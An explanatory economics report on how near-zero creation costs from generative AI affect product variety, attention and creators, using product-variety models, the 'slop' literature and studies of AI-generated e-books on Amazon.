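# How near-zero content costs change the variety of products and the use of attention

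## What has become cheap and what has stayed scarce

Economists have long studied how many different products a market offers and how many it ought to offer, and their models depend largely on the cost of creating a new product. Generative AI is software that produces text, images, music or video on request. In a few years, it has cut the cost of creating a book, picture or song from months of skilled work to a few dollars or less, while people still have about as many free hours as before. This report is about how that combination affects the range of works on offer and the people who make them and choose among them.

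### Making, copying and finding

A novel has three kinds of cost. Its creation cost is the cost of writing it, and its copying cost is the cost of supplying each reader with a copy. Each reader also has to find the book among all the others and decide whether it is worth reading. The time and effort she spends looking past unsuitable books is her sorting cost.

Copying became nearly free long before generative AI. Goldfarb and Tucker (2019), in *Digital Economics*, a survey of research on how digital technology changes markets, put the cost of replicating digital goods at zero. Once a novel exists as a file, another copy costs practically nothing, and one person reading it doesn't stop anyone else from reading it. Search engines also made products easier to find, but searching still takes time and effort. Some of the studies that Goldfarb and Tucker review put a value on the time and effort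 a shopper spends on one extra click, and the estimates are higher than one might expect. Shoppers therefore stop searching sooner than they would if it took no time or effort.

What generative AI lowers is the creation cost, and here the phrase "marginal cost" causes confusion. Marginal cost is the cost of one more unit, and a publisher can add a unit in two ways, by selling one more copy or by putting out one more title. Economists who study product variety keep the two apart. For a title that sells *q* copies they write

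total cost = *F* + *c* × *q*

where *F* is the creation cost, which the publisher pays once however many copies sell, and *c* is the copying cost. So when people say that AI has brought the marginal cost of content close to zero, they mean the cost of one more title, which in these models is *F*, the fixed cost per product. The cost of one more copy, *c*, was close to zero already.

If each copy brings in *p*, a title must sell *F* / (*p* − *c*) copies to break even. Lowering *c* helps bestsellers most because it saves a little on every copy, while lowering *F* can let a book with few buyers break even.

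### The price of a novel

AI companies charge by the token, a chunk of text that may be a whole word or part of one. A token is about three-quarters of an English word, according to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*, so a 100,000-word novel is about 133,000 output tokens. In late 2026, the strongest models cost $20 to $40 per million output tokens, according to the price lists in OpenAI's *Flagship models*, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* and Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform*. OpenAI also sells a cheaper model for $10 per million.

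| Model | Price per million output tokens | Price of 133,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | $40 | $5.32 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | $40 | $5.32 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google Cloud) | $20 | $2.66 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | $10 | $1.33 |

Most human authors need six months to a year to write a book, according to a 2021 survey in Reedsy's *How long does it take to write a book?* (2022). In *How Long Does It Take To Write A Novel?*, the novelist Anne Charnock reports that outlining, drafting and editing her second novel took 222 working days, which she logged in a spreadsheet. The novel was roughly 70,000 words, so she averaged about 315 words a day. At that pace, 100,000 words would take about 317 working days, well over a year of five-day weeks.

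The $5.32 covers only raw text and leaves out several other costs. Many models generate hidden reasoning tokens before they answer, and OpenAI bills these as output. If a model generates three hidden tokens for each one it prints, the $5.32 becomes about $21.

A single request does not produce a good novel. Wan and Chen (2026) explain in *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking* that characters, events and planted clues pile up as a story grows, and each new chapter has to agree with all of them. Even reaching the right length is difficult. When they asked for a 10,000-word story in a single request, only 21% of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's first attempts came within 20% of that length, compared with 74% of GPT-5.6 Luna's. Their system writes one chapter at a time, and after each one the model updates a structured record of each character's situation, past events and unresolved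 setups. Stories written this way kept their consistency and quality up to 100,000 words, as rated by AI models. With an inexpensive model, the process cost 13 to 17 cents per 10,000 words, or less than $2 for a 100,000-word novel.

More elaborate methods cost more. *From Personas to Plot* (2026) describes a system in which separate AI agents act as characters, narrator and critic. The system generates a 100-page story for about $30. At 300 words a page, a 100,000-word novel would cost about $100 if the cost rises in proportion to length.

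Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers*, took another route and fine-tuned a model, meaning that they trained it further, on the complete works of one author at a time. Training plus 100,000 words of output cost a median of $81 per author. They put this at about 0.3% of what the professionally trained writers in their study would charge for a manuscript of that length, which implies a fee of around $27,000. (OpenAI has since closed fine-tuning to new users.)

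These figures all leave out the human work of writing prompts, choosing between drafts, editing, commissioning a cover and promoting the book. Covers have also become cheap, since Google Cloud charges roughly 3 to 13 cents for an image of about one megapixel. But Charnock spent half of her recorded time on editing, and more rounds followed once the publisher had the manuscript. Someone who edited a 70,000-word AI draft as thoroughly as she edited her own would still have about 110 days of work. The creation cost therefore falls almost to zero only for people who publish more or less what the model gives them. For a careful writer who uses AI for the first draft, the saving might be nearer to half. Promotion may not get cheaper at all, because it buys attention, which is still scarce.

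Some people do publish more or less what the model gives them. A writer using the pseudonym Coral Hart produced more than 200 romance novels in a year with Anthropic's Claude, under 21 pen names, Futurism reported, citing her interview with The New York Times. She finished one in 45 minutes during the interview. She sells them on Amazon without telling buyers that AI wrote them, according to Gizmodo's *For Some Reason, Someone Who Generates AI Slop Books Has Unmasked Herself*. None was a big hit, but together they sold about 50,000 copies and brought in a six-figure sum.

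Six figures from 50,000 copies is at least $2 a copy, and 50,000 copies across 200 titles is about 250 copies each. At $2 a copy, a book that cost $27,000 to write must sell 13,500 copies to break even, one that cost $100 to generate must sell 50, and one that cost $5.32 must sell three. A title with 250 buyers would have lost money at the old creation cost, though people wrote such books anyway out of love or hope. At the new costs, it makes a profit.

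### The hours in a day

Americans aged 15 and over had an average of 5.16 hours a day for leisure and sports in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Americans age 15 and over read for an average of 16 minutes* (2026). They spent 2.6 of those hours watching television and 16 minutes reading for personal interest. Sixteen minutes a day is about 97 hours a year. At 250 words a minute, a 100,000-word novel takes between six and seven hours to read, so someone who read only novels for 16 minutes a day would finish 14 or 15 a year.

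Amazon's monthly e-book releases have roughly tripled since 2022 and passed 300,000 by late 2025, according to *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market* (2026), a digest from the US National Bureau of Economic Research. If our average reader gave one minute to each new title from a single month, enough to read the description and a few lines, it would take all her reading time for 51 years. Readers instead rely on curation by bestseller lists, friends, reviewers and recommendation software, without which a catalogue of that size would be unusable.

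*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models the spread of AI as a race between the cost to automate, which falls exponentially as computing power and knowledge accumulate, and the cost to verify, which does not fall as fast because it depends on human time and experience. The model covers work in general, but it fits novels well, since software can write one in under an hour but a person still has to read it to know whether it is good. *Dream machine* (2026), an essay on the creative industries, predicts that the attention each unit of output receives will fall, sharply in some categories and more gradually in others. A decline seems hard to avoid if output multiplies and people's hours do not.

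### Some terms, with examples

*Variety* is the number of distinct products on offer, and *diversity* is how different they are from one another. A shop with forty brands of strawberry jam has more variety but less diversity than a shop with one jar of jam from each of ten fruits. AI can clearly raise variety, but it may not raise diversity, since 200 romance novels from one writer and one model may be quite similar.

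Products also differ in two ways that call for different treatment. Some people like dark chocolate and others like milk, which is a difference in taste that economists call *horizontal* differentiation. At the same price, nearly everybody prefers an umbrella that doesn't leak to one that does, which is a difference in quality, or *vertical* differentiation. *Match value* is how well a product fits one person's taste, apart from its general quality. A well-made dark chocolate bar has high quality but a very low match value for somebody who can't stand dark chocolate.

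Taste and quality are harder to separate with books. In the experiment by Chakrabarty and colleagues, readers saw pairs of short excerpts, one by a human and one by an AI, and judged which was better written. Readers with a graduate degree in creative writing agreed with one another moderately well, scoring 0.41 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement. College-educated general readers scored 0.08. The researchers had expected a result like this because ordinary readers' tastes are so diverse. If that explanation is right, much of what a critic would call quality is a matter of taste in the mass market, and a flood of books that critics think poor may still contain many that somebody likes.

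*Consumer surplus* is the most buyers would have paid for what they get, minus what they did pay. A woman who would have paid up to $12 for a paperback and finds it at $5 has a surplus of $7. Economists add up these gains to compare one state of a market with another. The usual figure leaves out the time and effort spent sorting through products. If she first spent half an hour looking through unsuitable books, and would have paid $4 to avoid that, she is only $3 better off.

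*Crowding out* is a fall in the output of human creators caused by competition from AI-made work. It happens if a café replaces its Friday jazz trio with AI-generated music and the musicians give up playing. If the café keeps the trio on Fridays and plays AI music on other days, when it used to be silent, the two coexist. *Dilution* is a fall in revenue per performer. If four buskers work a street that used to have one, and passers-by give the same total amount, each busker earns less even though nobody has stopped playing. Dilution can later lead to crowding out if some buskers quit because they earn too little.

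### AI slop

Much of the public argument about cheap content is about "slop", a word people use loosely for any AI output they dislike. *Why Slop Matters* (Kommers, Duede and colleagues, 2026) describes slop more carefully, using three features.

One feature of slop is superficial competence. The work shows a skill that would take real expertise without AI, but it has little substance, craft or intention. Examples are the office memo with perfect grammar and "Shrimp Jesus", an absurd but photorealistic religious image. Another feature is asymmetric effort, meaning that the work took far less effort to make than it would have without AI. Slop can still take some effort, as when somebody tries a dozen prompts to get exactly the silly picture they want. The last feature is mass producibility, meaning that the work comes from a system that can produce and distribute any quantity of it to a huge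 audience, even when each item is meant for one person.

Kommers and colleagues treat these features as a family resemblance rather than a strict test, and they doubt that anyone will find a formal boundary between slop and everything else. They also don't consider slop worthless, arguing among other things that it supplies content people want and that humans could not profitably make. Their description is useful here because it ties slop to the cost of creating content. Low cost alone explains the low effort and the mass production, but the missing substance depends on how good the model is and what people do with its output.

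AI-made work need not be slop. In an experiment by Chakrabarty and colleagues, human writers and AI models each wrote excerpts of up to 450 words in the style of 50 award-winning authors, and readers chose between them without knowing which was which. When the models had only instructions and examples, trained readers strongly preferred the human excerpts for writing quality. Their odds of picking the AI excerpt were 0.13 times their odds of picking the human one. General readers leaned towards the AI, and the figure for them was 1.82. Once the models were fine-tuned on an author's complete works, both groups preferred the AI, with figures of 1.87 for trained readers and 5.42 for general readers.

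A 450-word excerpt cannot show whether a novel's plot holds together, but the models used, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, are now several generations old. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) reports the same pattern from a similar experiment, along with interviews in which the writers learned that they had preferred the machine's work. Many of them responded that the worth of writing lies in the process and intention behind it rather than in the quality of the text. A well-made AI novel will lack something important for readers who share this view, but not for those who only want entertainment.

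If another novel costs five dollars to produce, or even a hundred, how many novels are worth having? And what happens to readers and writers when nobody can look at more than a small fraction of the novels available?

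## How many products a market should have

A novel is worth writing if its readers gain more from it than it costs to write and copy. Publishers instead look at what a book earns, which can be less than it is worth to its readers or more than it adds to what they already had. Michael Spence worked through the consequences in *Product Selection, Fixed Costs, and Monopolistic Competition* (1976). Dixit and Stiglitz reached very similar results a year later in *Monopolistic Competition and Optimum Product Diversity*.

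Both papers start from the trade-off that each new product suits some people better than anything already on sale but adds a creation cost. A publisher who sells 10,000 copies of one novel pays that cost once. Selling 1,000 copies of each of ten novels means paying it ten times, but fewer readers end up with a book they only half like. Dixit and Stiglitz describe this as a choice between quantity and diversity, but by diversity they mean variety, the number of products.

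### A formula for the number of products

In the simplest version of the Dixit-Stiglitz model, people spend a fixed sum *E* on a group of products, say novels. Each novel costs *F* to create and *c* per copy. Sigma (*σ*) measures how easily buyers substitute one novel for another. If *σ* is 5, a publisher who raises a novel's price by 1% loses about 5% of its sales.

Publishers who face such buyers do best to charge *c* × *σ* / (*σ* − 1), which is 25% above the copying cost when *σ* is 5. One-fifth of each sale is then left over to pay for creation, and in general the share is 1/*σ*. If *n* novels split the spending equally, each brings in *E*/*n* and has *E*/(*nσ*) left over. New novels keep arriving until that sum only just covers *F*, so

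*n* = *E* / (*σF*)

With $1 million of spending, a *σ* of 5 and a creation cost of $10,000, the market has 20 novels. If the creation cost falls to $100, it has 2,000. People still buy the same total number of copies, so each title sells a hundredth of what it sold before.

The copying cost does not appear in the formula. Cheaper copying lowers prices and increases the number of copies sold, but it adds no titles as long as spending stays the same. Halving the cost of creating a title doubles the number of titles.

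Buyers gain much less than the increase in titles suggests. In this model, the cost of getting a given amount of satisfaction from novels is divided by *n*^(1/(*σ* − 1)) when the number of titles is multiplied by *n*. With *σ* at 5, 100 times as many titles cuts that cost by a factor of about 3.2, so readers with 2,000 titles could get for $316,000 what used to cost them $1 million. The size of the gain depends heavily on how alike the products are.

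| Ease of substitution (*σ*) | Increase in products when creation cost falls 100-fold | Fall in the sector's cost of living |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100-fold | 10-fold |
| 5 | 100-fold | 3.2-fold |
| 10 | 100-fold | 1.7-fold |

If new novels are close copies of old ones, the bottom row is the relevant one.

Dixit and Stiglitz found that the market offers exactly as many products as a planner would choose if every product had to cover its own costs, though many economists had vaguely believed that such markets offer too many. If a government could instead cover creation costs out of taxes and have every title sell at its copying cost, the best number would be higher, by about a quarter when *σ* is 5 and the sector takes a small part of people's spending. When *σ* varies with how much people buy, the market can offer too many or too few products, though they thought too few was more likely.

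The model's typical consumer buys a little of everything, which fits novels badly. With 2,000 titles, she would read a few pages of each. Dixit and Stiglitz point out that this consumer can also stand for a crowd of people who each buy different products. That is more realistic, but each reader then has to know which of the 2,000 titles suit her.

### Opera and football

So far this section has treated all products as equally good and equally costly. Dixit and Stiglitz also looked at products that differ, and found that the market is biased against those that a few people want intensely. Their example is opera compared with football matches.

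Suppose an opera has ten fans, who would pay $100, $90, $80 and so on down to $10 for a ticket. At a price of $50, six of them come, and the opera takes in $300, although the performance is worth $450 to those six. A football match has 50 fans who would each pay $8, so it can take in $400, its full value to them. If each event costs $350 to stage, the match makes a profit and the opera makes a loss, even though the opera would leave people $100 better off in total, compared with $50 for the match.

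If the cost of both events falls to $35, both go ahead. But if only football becomes cheaper, the opera may lose sales. Suppose one of the football fans would have paid $50 for the opera if there had been no match that night. Her ticket would have brought the opera's revenue to $350, just enough to break even, so the match is the reason it doesn't go ahead. Dixit and Stiglitz describe cases like this, in which restricting the product with the less devoted buyers would leave people better off overall. Such cases may matter for novels, because AI has cut the cost of some kinds far more than others.

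### Sales taken from others

The opera lost a customer to the match, and the match's organisers had no reason to care. Mankiw and Whinston (1986), in *Free entry and social inefficiency*, made this the centre of their analysis. They asked what one more product adds to the welfare of everyone, buyers and sellers together, and split the answer into parts:

gain to society = the new seller's profit − the profit other sellers lose + the value to buyers that the new seller can't charge for

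The middle term is business stealing. Suppose a new thriller costs $500 to write and sells 300 copies at a margin of $5, so its publisher makes $1,000. If 260 of those buyers would otherwise have bought another thriller with the same margin, other publishers lose $1,300. Sellers as a group are $300 worse off, so the new thriller is good for society only if its readers together gain at least $300 more from it than from what they would have read instead.

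Business stealing pushes a market towards too many products, while the value that sellers can't capture pushes it towards too few. Under Spence's assumptions, uncaptured value always outweighs business stealing, so the market has too few products. Mankiw and Whinston found another plausible pattern of demand for which the market always has too many. We therefore can't tell from theory alone whether there were too many novels before AI.

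When products are identical, there is no variety to value, and business stealing has the field to itself. Mankiw and Whinston worked out an example in which identical sellers each decide how much to produce:

| Best number of sellers | Number that enter | Loss, as a share of the most the market could be worth |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 7.8% |
| 5 | 13 | 5.2% |
| 8 | 26 | 3.8% |

As entry costs fall in the lower rows, the surplus of sellers grows from four to 18, but the loss halves. Mankiw and Whinston proved that, for varied products as well as identical ones, the loss from having the wrong number of sellers approaches zero as the cost of entry does, even if the excess number grows without limit. This happens because more sellers drive prices down towards the cost of a copy, which shrinks total profit before entry costs. Sellers enter only while that profit can cover the cost of entry, so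 their total spending on entry shrinks too.

This depends on prices falling. If sellers behave as a cartel and keep the price up, new ones enter until entry costs use up the cartel's whole profit. A profit of $100,000 would draw in ten sellers if entry costs $10,000 each, or 10,000 sellers if it costs $10. In Mankiw and Whinston's example, the loss stays at half of the market's potential value, however low the entry cost. A music service that pays artists from a fixed pool of subscription money is like the cartel in that adding songs does not shrink the pool. Songs differ from one another, though, so not all the money spent making them is wasted.

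Radio gives an idea of how large these effects can be. Berry and Waldfogel (1999), in *Free Entry and Social Inefficiency in Radio Broadcasting*, estimated that free entry cost stations and advertisers 45% of the industry's revenue compared with the best number of stations. That estimate leaves out the benefit to listeners, whom stations can't charge. If an extra bit of programming was worth about three times as much to listeners as the extra audience was to advertisers, free entry produced the right number of stations. Judging whether there are too many stations therefore requires knowing how much listeners value programming, which can't be learned from prices. The same is true of free videos and songs.

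### Prints on a colour wheel

*Monopolistic Competition with Outside Goods* (Salop, 1979) makes the number of products easy to picture with a model that places shops around a circle. Harold Hotelling's 1929 model placed them along a straight line, and Salop used a circle so that no shop would sit at an end.

Suppose a market sells abstract prints, each with one dominant colour, and every possible colour has a place on a colour wheel. There are 10,000 buyers, whose favourite colours are spread evenly around the wheel, and each buys exactly one print. A buyer likes a print less the further its colour is from her favourite. Economists call this loss the travel cost, because the buyers in Hotelling's model had to walk to the shop. If the travel cost is $4 for a full trip around the wheel, a print one-twentieth of the way round from a buyer's favourite colour is worth 20 cents less to her than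 a print in that colour.

Suppose there are ten evenly spaced prints with 1,000 buyers each. A seller who raises his price by one cent gains $10 from his 1,000 buyers, but he loses about 25 who were almost indifferent between his print and a neighbour's. If he makes 40 cents on each print, losing those 25 buyers costs him $10, which cancels the gain. So prices settle at a margin of 40 cents. *The Circle Model*, a textbook chapter, derives the general rule that the margin equals the travel cost *t* divided by the number of products *n*.

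With *M* buyers, each seller has *M*/*n* customers and makes *t*/*n* on each, which comes to *tM*/*n*² before the creation cost. New prints arrive until this equals *F*, so the market number is

*n* = √(*tM* / *F*)

If a print costs $400 to create, that is √(4 × 10,000 / 400) = 10.

To find the best number, we can ignore prices. Every buyer takes one print whatever it costs, so the price only moves money from buyers to sellers. What matters is the total of disappointment and creation costs. The average buyer is 1/(4*n*) of the wheel away from the nearest print, so the total is

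*tM* / (4*n*) + *nF*

With the market's ten prints, the total cost is $5,000, made up of $1,000 of disappointment and $4,000 of creation costs. With five prints, each part is $2,000, and the total of $4,000 is the lowest possible, so the market wastes $1,000. In general, the best number of prints is half the number the market produces.

The tenth print is wasteful because it costs $400 and reduces buyers' disappointment by only about $111. Its seller still breaks even because nearly all of his revenue would otherwise have gone to other sellers.

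Now let creation become cheaper.

| Creation cost per print | Market number | Best number | Total cost in the market | Waste |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $400 | 10 | 5 | $5,000 | $1,000 |
| $4 | 100 | 50 | $500 | $100 |
| $0.04 | 1,000 | 500 | $50 | $10 |

The market always has twice as many prints as it should. The number of surplus prints grows from five to 500, but the waste shrinks by a factor of ten at each step. The total cost is $500 in the overstocked market with $4 prints, compared with $4,000 in the ideal market with $400 prints.

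In the basic circle, people buy one print at any price. In *Markups and Entry in a Circular Hotelling Model*, Barro (2024) lets them buy more when prices are lower and still finds too many sellers for realistic values. He puts the best number of sellers at about 70% of the market number, but that figure looks like a slip. If buyers don't respond to price at all, his model is the basic circle, where the exact answer is 50%. His approximation drops a term as large as one that he keeps, and restoring it gives 50%.

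*Product differentiation, economies of scale and entry* (Gu and Wenzel, 2026) examines goods that cost less per unit to make as a firm's output grows. Each new firm also raises its rivals' unit costs by taking some of their volume, and the market ends up with more than twice the best number of firms. This could apply to printed books, which cost less per copy in a long print run, but it hardly applies to e-books.

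If creation costs fall 100-fold, the number of products rises 10-fold on the circle and 100-fold in the Dixit-Stiglitz model. On the circle, each new product sits between two neighbours, so adding products brings neighbours closer together and thins margins. In the Dixit-Stiglitz model, the two-thousandth novel is as different from all the others as the second was from the first. The circle seems the better guide for AI novels written to a popular formula.

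In both models, a very cheap product that few people want does little harm. If cheap creation causes serious harm, the cause must be something these models leave out. On the colour wheel, buyers know every print and its price without searching. All the prints are equally good and cost the same to make, and each seller knows in advance how well his will sell.

### Wants too small to serve

Kommers and colleagues use the idea of optimum product diversity to explain why people make and consume so much slop. They accept that there is plenty of content in total, but argue that any given person would gladly read or watch things that do not exist because too few others share the interest to cover the cost of making them.

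A murder mystery set in a beekeeping club might have 300 potential readers who would each pay up to $10, so it would be worth $3,000 to them. At a price of $4, it could bring in $1,200. If it costs $27,000 to write, nobody will write it for money, and it isn't worth writing, because it costs nine times its value to readers. If it costs $2,000, it is worth writing but would still lose money. If it costs $100, somebody can write it at a profit, and the writer and readers together are $2,900 better off.

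So there were two kinds of unserved niche, and only the $2,000 kind was a market failure. Berry, Eizenberg and Waldfogel (2014) make a similar distinction in *Fixed Costs and the Product Market Treatment of Preference Minorities*. They note that when fixed costs are large, people with majority tastes are well documented to get more variety than people with minority tastes, but that this does not by itself show that the market is biased. Cheap creation helps both kinds of niche.

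The argument also explains works made for one person. Kommers and colleagues mention a picture of yourself walking on the moon, and videos that interest you only because a relative is in them. Someone who would pay 50 cents for such a picture could never have hired an illustrator.

The argument is weaker as an explanation of slop in general. Kommers and colleagues ask why slop keeps spreading if it has so little value, and answer that it meets some need. Business stealing is another possible answer. A novel that costs $5.32 to generate makes a profit of 68 cents if it sells three copies at $2 each. If all three buyers would otherwise have bought a book they liked just as much, then nobody needed the novel, other authors lose $6, and the world is $5.32 worse off, but the novel's author still profits by publishing it.

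Some of the uses Kommers and colleagues describe serve the maker more than the audience, such as work reports that the employee considers unimportant, or propaganda for a dictator. Even when readers buy willingly, sales alone don't show whether the extra products benefit them. Coral Hart's modest sales per title would fit either her having found 200 neglected niches or her having taken a few sales from each of many similar books. To tell which, we would need to know whether her readers bought more books in total or enjoyed hers more than the ones they gave up.

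The other weak point is the claim by Kommers and colleagues that cheap AI content removes the usual costs of finding or generating something that suits you. This is nearly true for a reader who asks a chatbot for a beekeeping mystery. She only has to describe what she wants and see whether she likes the result, instead of searching a catalogue.

When someone else publishes a mystery, the 300 people who would enjoy it are scattered among millions, and each of them has to learn that it exists in a month when 300,000 other e-books come out. If one in ten does, the book brings in $120, just enough to cover a creation cost of $100. If one in 50 does, it brings in $24. The author earns $4 per reader, so advertising loses money if it costs more than that for each reader it brings in. Some niches that were once too small to cover the cost of writing a book may now be too small to cover the cost of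 telling readers about it.

Even on the colour wheel, a little time spent looking can cancel the buyer's gain from having more prints. When the number of prints rises from ten to 100, the average buyer gains 45 cents, 36 from lower prices and nine from a better match. If she values her time at $15 an hour, 45 cents is worth 108 seconds. She has 90 more prints to look at, so if each takes her longer than 1.2 seconds, she is worse off than she was with ten. *Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock* (2026) adds a similar burden, which grows with the volume of AI content, to a model in which products differ in quality. If that burden is heavy enough, cheaper AI content makes people worse off overall, even though prices fall.

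## More attempts when nobody can predict success

Unlike the print sellers on the colour wheel, publishers and record labels don't know how well a product will sell before they make it. The screenwriter William Goldman wrote that "nobody knows anything" about which films will succeed. *Quality Predictability and the Welfare Benefits from New Products* (Aguiar and Waldfogel, 2018) cites industry estimates that only about one new film in ten succeeds commercially, and that books and music have similar success rates.

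If nobody can tell which works will succeed, each new one is a gamble. Suppose a manuscript has one chance in 500 of earning $50,000 and will otherwise earn nothing. It earns $100 on average, so nobody would spend $27,000 to have it written. At $5.32 a book, someone can publish 500 such manuscripts for $2,660 and expect one hit on average, although there is a 37% chance that all fail. If one succeeds, readers get a book that no publisher would have paid for, but 499 books that hardly anybody wants are published too.

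Extra works can be worth more than their average quality suggests when success is hard to predict. Suppose a record label can afford to record two of six bands, and a listener has time for two albums. The six albums would be worth $10, $8, $4, $3, $2 and $1 to her. If the label can judge the bands perfectly, it records the $10 and $8 albums. When recording becomes cheap and the other four come out, she gains nothing. Now suppose the label judges badly and picks the $8 and $2 albums. The four it refused are worth $4.50 on average, less than the $5 average of the two it chose. But one of the four is the $10 album, so when they come out she can replace the $2 album with it and gain $8.

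### Two kinds of long tail

Economists first measured the value of online variety by looking at books that already existed. In *Consumer Surplus in the Digital Economy*, Brynjolfsson, Hu and Smith (2003) estimated what American readers gained in 2000 from being able to buy obscure titles online. They defined these as titles outside the 100,000 best sellers, which a physical shop would not normally stock. Such titles made up about 39% of Amazon's book sales and gave readers a surplus of $731 million to $1.03 billion, at least five times the gain from lower prices due to online competition. The journalist Chris Anderson later named this pattern of many products with few buyers each "the long tail".

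Brynjolfsson, Hu and Smith (2009), in *A Longer Tail?*, later used better data for 2008 and found that sales fall faster among very obscure books than they had assumed. Obscure titles made up 36.7% of Amazon's sales that year by their new method, compared with 83% by their old one, so their estimate for 2000 was probably too high as well. The surplus had still grown to between $3.93 billion and $5.04 billion, partly because people bought far more of their books online. Quan and Williams (2018), in *Product variety, across‐market demand heterogeneity, and the value of online retail*, found that the gains from online variety are 45% lower than earlier studies suggested, because tastes differ from place to place and local shops already stock much of what local customers want.

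These estimates all concern access to works that would exist anyway. Aguiar and Waldfogel pointed out that cheap technology also leads to the release of works that would otherwise never have come out, an effect they called the long tail in production. In recorded music, which they studied, worldwide revenue fell by 70% after 1999, yet the number of new releases tripled between 2000 and 2008 because recording, promoting and distributing a song had become much cheaper.

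Valuing the extra songs requires an assumption about which ones would have come out anyway. One study took American music sales for 2011 and removed two-thirds of that year's new songs, about 90,000, in two ways. The first calculation assumes that labels can foresee exactly what will sell, so it removes the songs that sold least. The second assumes that labels have only a forecast based on facts such as the artist's past sales, genre and record label, so it removes the songs with the poorest forecasts. The forecast explains about 32% of the variation in how much people liked the songs, so some songs with poor forecasts turn out to be hits.

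Losing the songs that looked least promising would have cost listeners $10.09 million, 19.8 times the $0.51 million cost of losing the songs that sold least. That ratio barely changes with how easily listeners substitute one song for another. Both sums are tiny in a market worth $7 billion, since listeners would still have had over two million older songs. Aguiar and Waldfogel roughly estimated that the extra songs from every year since 2000 together brought a benefit of about $43 million in 2011.

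In their model, the cost of releasing a song had to fall from about $1,800 to $19 to triple the number of releases. A similar proportional fall would multiply the number of products by ten in the circle model and by 100 in the Dixit-Stiglitz model. The increase is smaller in their model because each additional song has poorer prospects than the one before.

The value of extra songs depends heavily on how well labels can predict success, and the evidence on that is weaker. A forecast from sales records leaves out what people at a label learn from hearing the song and meeting the band. When Aguiar and Waldfogel added information that raised the explained share of the variation from 32% to 43%, the ratio fell from 19.8 to 7.6. Extra songs also have little value if nobody finds them, but Aguiar and Waldfogel's earlier work gives some reassurance, since it found that new artists and independent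 labels were taking a growing share of the best-selling music.

### Five times as many draws

Cheaper recording left the songwriting to musicians, but generative AI changes the quality of new works as well as their number. *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products* (Reimers and Waldfogel, 2026) illustrates both effects with a simulation. Before AI there are 200,000 works, whose quality follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1. Afterwards there are a million works, with the same spread but an average of −0.5. Quality here means whatever makes people buy a work. In the simplest version of the paper's demand model, a work one unit better sells about 2.7 times as many copies.

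The average work is now worse, but the 10,000th-best work is better. It used to be at the top 5% mark, with a quality of 1.64. Among a million works, it is at the top 1% mark, which is 2.33 above the average. The average is now −0.5, so its quality is 2.33 − 0.5 = 1.83.

The 200th-best work moves from the top 0.1% mark to the top 0.02% mark, and its quality falls slightly, from 3.09 to 3.54 − 0.5 = 3.04. Reimers and Waldfogel use this work as their example of an improvement, which is wrong for these numbers. Luck in the simulated draws may explain it, since it would make the 200th-best work look better about one time in 25. Quality is unchanged at around the 740th-best work.

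When quality follows a bell curve, making more works improves the top ranks least, because the curve thins out faster and faster towards the top. Producing five times as many works raises the quality of the 10,000th best by 0.68 units, the 200th best by 0.45 and the best by only about a third of a unit. If average quality also falls by half a unit, the best and 200th best works are worse than before, but the 10,000th best is still better.

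This comparison replaces the old batch with a new one, but people may keep writing as before while AI works are added to theirs. Suppose the 200,000 human works stay the same and people add 800,000 AI works. For the overall average to be −0.5, the AI works must average −0.625. The table gives the quality at three ranks. In the last column, the AI works have half the spread of the human ones.

| Rank | 200,000 human works | One million works, average −0.5 | Human works plus varied AI works | Human works plus uniform AI works |
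|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200th | 3.09 | 3.04 | 3.19 | 3.09 |
| 10,000th | 1.64 | 1.83 | 1.91 | 1.64 |
| 100,000th | 0.00 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.31 |

Adding AI works without removing any old ones cannot make the work at any rank worse. Whether the upper ranks improve depends on how much the AI works vary in quality. If they vary as much as human works, even the 200th best work is better than before. If they have half the spread, only about two of the 800,000 AI works are good enough to reach the old top 10,000, and all the improvement comes at lower ranks.

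In *The Economics of Book Slop*, a podcast episode about an early version of the paper, the economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin suspected that AI books are of this uniform kind. They thought that human writing produces a few works far better than the rest, while language models tend towards the most typical output. They also questioned the whole idea of draws, because popularity itself attracts readers, so two equally good books can sell very differently. If hits come about in that way, more draws change which books become hits without making the hits better.

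### Measuring ten million e-books

Reimers and Waldfogel sampled new e-books on Amazon. For each of 30 categories and each month from 2020 to 2025, they searched for new English-language titles and took ten random pages of results with 16 titles each. This gave them 331,360 of the roughly ten million e-books that came out in those years. They weighted the sample so that categories and months with more new titles counted for more.

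Monthly releases roughly tripled from about 100,000, but growth varied greatly between categories. The busiest month of 2025 had 9.1 times as many new travel books as the busiest month of 2022, 6.9 times as many books on sports and the outdoors, and 5.3 times as many self-help books. Literature and fiction grew only 1.3-fold, and education and teaching shrank slightly. The boom did not show up at first in the number of new ISBNs, the codes that identify published books, because many people who publish their own e-books never get one. That number fell from 2.74 million in 2023 to 2.37 million in 2024, then rose to 4.17 million in 2025, according to Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*.

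Reimers and Waldfogel then ran the free 1,000-word previews of 48,193 of the books through Pangram Labs' AI detector. They counted a book as an AI book unless the detector classified its preview as entirely human-written. The detector flagged almost nothing from before 2023, so false alarms seem to be rare. It flagged 30% of new titles by the end of 2023, 45% by the end of 2024 and more than 60% late in 2025. These shares are close to what they would be if AI accounted for all the growth in releases since 2022.

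A thousand-word preview is only 1% of a 100,000-word novel, though, and authors may take more care with the opening than with later chapters. Chakrabarty and colleagues scanned the full texts of self-published genre fiction and found that in 17% of the books, some of the text was AI-generated, but no more than a quarter of it. A preview could easily miss that text, so some of the books classified as human in the Amazon study are probably partly AI-generated. The detector also cannot distinguish a book generated in an afternoon from one that an author drafted with AI and spent months revising.

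Amazon doesn't publish sales figures, so Reimers and Waldfogel instead used the number of ratings customers had left on each book by April 2026. An older book has had longer to collect ratings, so they estimated how many each book would have after six years. More than half of the sampled books had no ratings, so the researchers gave these a small number of ratings based on how often such books later received any.

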